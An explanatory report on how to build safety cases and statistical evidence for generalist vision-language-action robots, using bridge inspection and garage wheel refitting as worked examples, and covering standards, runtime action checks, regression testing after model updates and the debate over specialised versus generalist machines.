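A generalist robot can accept instructions such as "look for cracks", "check for corrosion" and "find loose bolts", but its probability of detection (POD) on one of these tasks is a poor predictor of its POD on the others. Human inspectors were far better at finding cracks on painted steel than on weathering steel. Even on painted steel, they were about 16 percentage points less likely to find a crack at a weld than one of the same length at a rivet hole.

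These differences have physical causes. In a photograph, a crack appears as a thin dark line and corrosion changes the colour and texture of a whole area, but a flaw inside a weld doesn't appear. Ultrasound can find the internal flaw, but coarse-grained metals scatter it and weaken the echo. A VLA's backbone was trained mostly on ordinary pictures, so it may recognise rust well but have had almost no training on ultrasonic signals.

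*Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges* (Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues, 2023) calculates this curve for a neural network that marks cracks in photographs. The paper notes that developers had not previously assessed such systems this way, which limited their use in planning inspections. The curve shows only how well the network detects cracks in photographs of steel.

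Five types of flaw, four materials and three sensors make 60 combinations, each needing its own curve. Even the minimal test, which requires finding all 29 flaws of one size, would take 1,740 flaws across those combinations, and a full curve needs several sizes. Campbell and colleagues had to grow many of their cracks by repeatedly loading steel specimens in a laboratory, so making that many flaws would be very expensive.

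Some combinations are physically impossible, and a technical justification can argue that success on the hardest cases covers the easier ones. That argument is riskier for a learned model, because a flaw that people detect easily may be hard for the model to detect if it was rare in the training data. The wording of the instruction must also be treated as an essential parameter, since "look for cracks" and "report any damage" may produce different detection rates.

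A bridge owner can avoid most of this work by narrowing the robot's task. If the robot looks only for three types of crack, on painted steel, with one camera and a fixed instruction, the minimal test requires 87 flaws. The robot's report should name those three types so that nobody takes "no defect found" to mean that the bolts are sound.

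## How can one safety argument cover many tasks and a changing model?

A garage that has followed the wheel acceptance plan has records of 29,956 refits, results from planted faults, a certificate for the arm and rules for stopping the fleet. None of these is enough on its own to justify letting the robot refit wheels. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have relied on safety cases for decades. Safety cases are harder to write for generalist robots because users keep adding tasks and developers keep changing the model.

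### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false, such as "Of every million wheels that the robot refits in this bay, at most ten leave the garage in a dangerous state." The evidence is test results, measurements and records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. In this example, if the robot gets at most 1 wheel in 10,000 wrong, and the check before release misses at most 1 in 10 of those, then at most ten bad wheels in a million leave the garage.

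Assumptions are claims the argument relies on but doesn't prove, such as that next winter's cars will resemble the ones in the trials. Doubts are specific reasons the claim might still be false, such as a wrong entry in the torque table. The writers should record each doubt and either answer it or mark it as unresolved.

People who already believe the machine is safe tend to skip that last step. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, criticised its safety case as a paperwork exercise by people who assumed the aircraft was safe. So an assessor from outside the project has to look for the doubts the writers left out.

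### Three frameworks for learned systems

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics the case has to address, from sensor faults to maintenance, but doesn't prescribe a design or an acceptable accident rate. It also requires the manufacturer to keep measuring after release whether the claims still hold. It has been used mainly for self-driving vehicles. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation*, a promotional page from a company that sells assessments, lists UL 4600 under vehicles and offers robot makers UL 3115, a general certification for AI products.

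The University of York published two free guides. AMLAS (2021) covers a single machine-learned component, such as a detector for cross-threaded nuts, in six stages:

1. Establish what the component does in the system and which safety requirements depend on it.
2. Turn those requirements into measurable ones, such as detecting 99% of crossed threads, in dim light too.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
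4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Test the model against the requirements, using data that played no part in its development.
6. Show that the requirements still hold once the component runs inside the whole system.

SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It begins with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios that can arise there, then covers safety requirements, design, failures and verification. One of its eight stages deals with what the system does outside the context its designers planned for.

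| Framework | What it needs | Why a generalist robot is a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A product whose uses the manufacturer can describe | The owner invents new uses after the sale |
| AMLAS | A component with a known role, and data that an assessor can examine | One model does everything, and few people can see the web data behind its backbone |
| SACE | An operating context that someone can define before analysing the hazards | Each instruction can change the task, the objects and the hazards |

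A garage with one bay and a fixed list of instructions can supply most of what the middle column requires, but not the backbone's training data, so its safety argument has to depend more on tests of the finished robot.

### A safety case for refitting a wheel

The main claim is the one about ten bad wheels in a million. It depends on five smaller claims, with illustrative numbers from the acceptance plan:

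| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The robot works only on cars and parts inside its operating domain | Registration lookup, parts list, 299 trials of each planted fault | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| It gets at most 1 wheel in 10,000 wrong | 29,956 error-free supervised refits with a frozen model | Cars unlike those in the trials |
| The check before release catches at least 9 in 10 of its errors | Planted errors, audits after 100 kilometres | Causes that affect the robot and the check alike |
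| The arm does not injure people in the bay | Certified stop and speed limit, assessment of the whole bay | A person the scanner cannot see |
| The other claims stay true in service | Wrench records, weekly error count | Slow changes that never trigger an alarm |

The claim about the check is the weakest of the five. Showing that the check catches 90% of errors requires at least 29 real errors. At one error in 10,000 refits, the plan's twenty robots would need 16 months to make that many, so this claim has to rely on planted errors.

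Combining claims also lowers confidence. If the garage shows the error rate and the catch rate with 95% confidence each, it is guaranteed only 90% confidence that both hold. To get 95% for the pair, it needs 97.5% for each, which takes about 36,900 error-free refits instead of 29,956 and 36 planted errors instead of 29. The extra testing is feasible, but most of the other doubts in the table have no number, and the assessor has to judge them.

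### Adding a second task

Suppose the garage also wants the robot to replace brake pads. The robot would have to take off the wheel, swap the pads and refit the wheel, so the jobs overlap.

| Evidence from the wheel task | Does it carry over to brake pads? |
|---|---|
| Certified stop and speed limit | Yes, but the garage has to reassess the bay for the tool that pushes back the brake piston |
| Wrench calibration | For the wheel nuts only, because the brake caliper's bolts need a different torque |
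| Planted wheel faults | For the wheel step only. A pad fitted backwards, grease on a pad and a caliper hanging by its hose are new faults |
| 29,956 error-free refits | For the wheel step only, with the same model, and if brake work leaves the hub just as clean |
| The mechanic's torque check | For the nuts only. The pads need a brake test, and someone has to pump the pedal before the car moves |
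| Records and recall procedure | Yes |

If the frozen model can already change brake pads, the garage only needs to add evidence for the new task. But if the developer retrains the model on recordings of brake work, the count of error-free wheel jobs starts again too. The garage can avoid this by keeping both versions on the same arm and using ordinary software to load the old one, approved for wheels, or the new one, approved for brakes. But when a car comes in for brakes, the old version must refit the wheel, starting from the state in which the new version left the hub.

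### Limits on what the robot may do

The simplest limit on what the robot may be asked to do is a list of approved tasks. The list must also fix the wording of each instruction, because rephrasing an instruction can change what the robot does. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) notes that it is hard to predict which phrasing will work. A mechanic should therefore choose "refit wheel" from a menu, and the software should send the model exactly the sentence that the testers used.

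Refusal deals with jobs that are on the list but fall outside the tested conditions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Or, the founder of a company called STATE16, proposes a separate layer that compares each proposed action with the permitted tasks, the site's rules and the quality of the sensor data. The layer can allow the action, change it, block it, switch to a fallback or call a person. The paper stresses that a model's high confidence in an action is not evidence that the action is safe. In one example, a warehouse robot has a harmless instruction and a working controller but an outdated map. The only check that would fail is whether the map is still reliable, and many systems lack that check. In the garage, a registration lookup and a barcode on the box of nuts can make some of these checks without any learned component.

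Approving skills separately doesn't guarantee that their combinations are safe. Ten approved skills can follow one another in 90 ordered pairs, and 299 trials of each pair would take one robot about six months at ten minutes a trial. A faster method is to write a contract for each skill, which states what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it ends. "Tighten nuts" might require five started nuts and tyres on the ground. In the Pentagon's earlier Assured Autonomy programme, Collins Aerospace and its partners worked on safety arguments of this kind for autonomous vehicles, with contracts precise enough for software to check. The method saves a lot of testing if the contracts are complete. If nobody wrote "no grease on the hub" into the contract for brake work, the wheel skill will start on a greasy hub because every written condition has been met.

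Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can reach. The robot first works on test cars, then on customers' cars while a mechanic marks and measures every nut. After that it can work unwatched, with a mechanic checking each wheel before the car is returned. Removing that check would tighten the error limit to 1 in 100,000. Showing that the robot meets this limit would take about 300,000 error-free refits, or 500 days for twenty robots. This is rarely worthwhile for wheels, because the check is quick. For interior trim, a garage could reach the final stage, with no check, within weeks.

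Supervised stages have a statistical trap, because a mechanic who steps in early prevents anyone from learning what the robot would have done. Yang and colleagues deal with this in their survey of a robot's whole life cycle. If *n* runs include *k* known failures and *m* runs that an intervention cut short, the true share of failures lies somewhere in

$$\left[\frac{k}{n},\ \frac{k+m}{n}\right]$$

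In their example of 500 runs with no known failures and 12 interventions, the range is 0 to 2.4%. For the wheel, suppose a mechanic stops the robot in 12 of 29,956 refits and nobody can tell how those would have ended. If all 12 count as errors, the garage has shown only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,500. Dropping these refits from the count as precautions would be a mistake, since the mechanic presumably stepped in because something looked wrong.

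### What SAFRON seeks and what it has produced

DARPA's *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, asks how far anyone can assure that robots with foundation models will "behave only as directed and intended". It seeks assurances with clear assumptions, which may be probabilistic, for robots that take natural-language commands in open environments. It also invites negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain kind has some short instruction that triggers a given behaviour. An assessor could use such a proof to rule out free-text instructions for dangerous work.

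The awards are small, each paying $100,000 to $300,000 for at most 12 months, which funds roughly one person's full-time work. Applications closed in January 2025, and DARPA lists the topic as still running but reports no results. The programme has produced two papers from 2026.

SAFECAST is a failure monitor that Rajaprakash and colleagues trained on deliberately varied runs. It worked better when they trained it in simulation and calibrated it on real runs than when they used real runs alone, which could make monitors cheaper to build. But they do not assume that the varied runs and the ordinary ones are statistically alike, so the improvement is an experimental finding and is not guaranteed in a new garage.

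The other is the study by Jeong and colleagues, which comes closer to the kind of assurance the programme wants. Their system leaves the VLA unchanged and learns what to say to it:

1. A vision-language model describes videos of the robot at work, step by step.
2. A language model writes 16 variations of these step-by-step instructions. The robot tries them, and the researchers keep the most successful.
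3. A steering model learns to give such instructions while the robot works.
4. A predictor estimates whether steering will help in the current scene. If its score is below a threshold, the robot gets the user's original instruction.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the system steers in at most a chosen share α of the scenes where steering would do harm. In familiar settings, the system improved π0.5's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. Like the monitors' guarantees, the limit on harmful steering depends on representative calibration data. It is also narrower than "harmless" in the paper's title suggests, because harm here means completing the task less often than with the original instruction. If the original instruction leads the robot to leave nuts loose, falling back on it does not prevent that.

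### When the model changes

Neural networks can lose an old skill while learning a new one because both depend on the same parameters, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Even a small addition can have a similar effect. When Jeong and colleagues trained their steering model only on the narrated videos, it helped in its training setting but did worse than the baseline in others.

A regression test repeats the old tests on the new version. It detects large losses quickly but often misses small ones. An update that gets one wheel in 100 wrong has only a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without an error. An update that raises the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, has a 74% chance of passing.

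Averages can hide a loss completely. Suppose the old version errs once in 10,000 refits on all cars, and 1% of cars have rusty studs. The new version halves the error rate on clean studs but errs once in 250 refits on rusty ones. Its average is about 1 in 11,200, slightly better than before. Yang and colleagues prevent this kind of trade with admission conditions that a new version has to meet in every critical case *s*:

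$$\min_{s}\,\mathrm{LCB}[p_{\text{succ}}(s)]\ge\tau_{\text{succ}}$$

$$\max_{s}\,\mathrm{UCB}[p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)]\le\tau_{\text{unsafe}}$$

$$\max_{s}\,Q_{0.99}[T_{\text{loop}}(s)]\le T_{\text{deadline}}$$

LCB and UCB are the lower and upper confidence bounds on the rates of success and unsafe actions, and the thresholds τ come from the risk analysis, before anyone has seen the results. The last condition requires the robot to complete 99% of its cycles, from sensing to movement, before a deadline. Yang and colleagues illustrate the conditions with two invented warehouse robots, each tested 1,000 times with people present:

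| | Model A | Model B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 94% | 91% | none for the average |
| Unsafe actions | 12 | 2 | |
| Upper bound on the unsafe rate | 1.91% | 0.60% | 1% |
| 99% of cycles finish within | 180 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |

Model A succeeds more often but fails the safety and timing conditions. Model B meets both, but its developers still have to show that it succeeds often enough in its worst critical case.

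These conditions are right for dangerous work, but meeting them takes a lot of effort because each critical case needs its own evidence. In another of the survey's examples, 100,000 runs through empty hospital corridors by day provide no evidence of how a robot would handle a wheelchair user on a wet floor at night. The conditions also cover only the listed cases. If "rusty studs" isn't on the list, the new version in the example above could pass.

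Yang and colleagues treat any change to a safety-relevant part as creating a new system that needs assessment. This needn't mean repeating every test. A garage could use rules like these:

| Change | What the garage repeats |
|---|---|
| New model parameters | Everything for each dangerous task that uses them, including the full count |
| New wording of an instruction | The planted faults and a new supervised period for that task |
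| New camera software | Timing, planted faults and a comparison with earlier runs |
| A thirteenth car model | Trials on that model only |
| Routine wrench calibration within tolerance | Nothing |

The survey recommends updating in four steps: run the new version without letting it move anything, release it to a few robots, compare it with the old version in every scenario, and then release it more widely or withdraw it according to thresholds set in advance. The first step is less informative for repair than for driving. The new policy's movements are never carried out, so the test can't show whether it would have cross-threaded a fastener.

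Evidence can also become outdated when nobody has changed the robot. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy* calls the remedy continual assurance, in which the safety case is provisional at design time and operators keep monitoring and updating it while the system is in service. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a fleet's average success falls from 96.2% to 94.25% only because harder jobs have become more common. In another, the fleet averages 82% but one site is at 72%. A garage chain should therefore report errors by site and by type of job. It should also track how close the robot is to each limit, because a robot can pass every review while its margin shrinks.

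After an incident, the operator adds it to the regression tests and goes back to the last approved version. Going back works only if someone has kept that version and it still runs on the current cameras and arm. The safety case should also name the person who may stop the fleet. If only the manufacturer may do so, a garage that finds a loose wheel on Friday evening may still have the robot working on Saturday.

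### Should generalists do high-stakes work at all?

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world. A robot can act cautiously in a new situation only if it detects that the situation is new. To do that, its internal representation must separate the unfamiliar from the familiar, and nobody can guarantee that it will for things nobody has anticipated. He adds that safety needs continuous upkeep, and that budget cuts and staff turnover in the team responsible for it may be a bigger threat than novelty.

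His argument is hard to rebut for a robot that accepts any instruction. It is weaker for wheels, because a torque wrench measures a nut the same way even if the robot has never seen that kind of car. It is much stronger for inspection, because the robot may report that a girder is sound if a crack looks unlike any in its training data, and no simple device can check the girder afterwards.

Others hold that bounded, quantified claims are enough. People already accept aircraft and bridges without proof that they can never fail, and an authority given a claim about ten wheels in a million knows what it is permitting. DARPA takes this view in its call, which accepts probabilistic assurances with clear assumptions. Dietterich's view is similar. He would have engineers state their assumptions openly and measure progress by how far these shrink. But a bound of 1 in 10,000 doesn't include the chance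 that an assumption is false. A 1 in 100 chance that the trial cars were unrepresentative may matter more than anything the 29,956 refits can settle.

The main argument for specialised machines is that they need less repeated testing. Suppose a garage wants robots for twenty dangerous jobs, each with the same limit as the wheel. Twenty specialised machines need about 600,000 error-free jobs between them, and so does the first version of a generalist. If the developer retrains the generalist every three months, each new version needs another 600,000, so the garage needs 2.4 million a year. A specialised machine's evidence stays valid as long as its program and the cars stay the same. An engineer can also read that program. Allen and colleagues' battery robot supports this view, since it worked most reliably without its learned detector.

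Few garages can afford twenty specialised machines or have space for them, and many repairs are too rare to justify one, although a generalist would have just as much trouble collecting 30,000 examples of a rare repair. On present evidence, a specialised machine is the better choice for a frequent, dangerous job such as refitting wheels, and a generalist could do supporting work such as fetching parts and removing trim. A developer who wants a generalist to compete for the dangerous jobs should offer a frozen version for each one and guarantee to support it for years.
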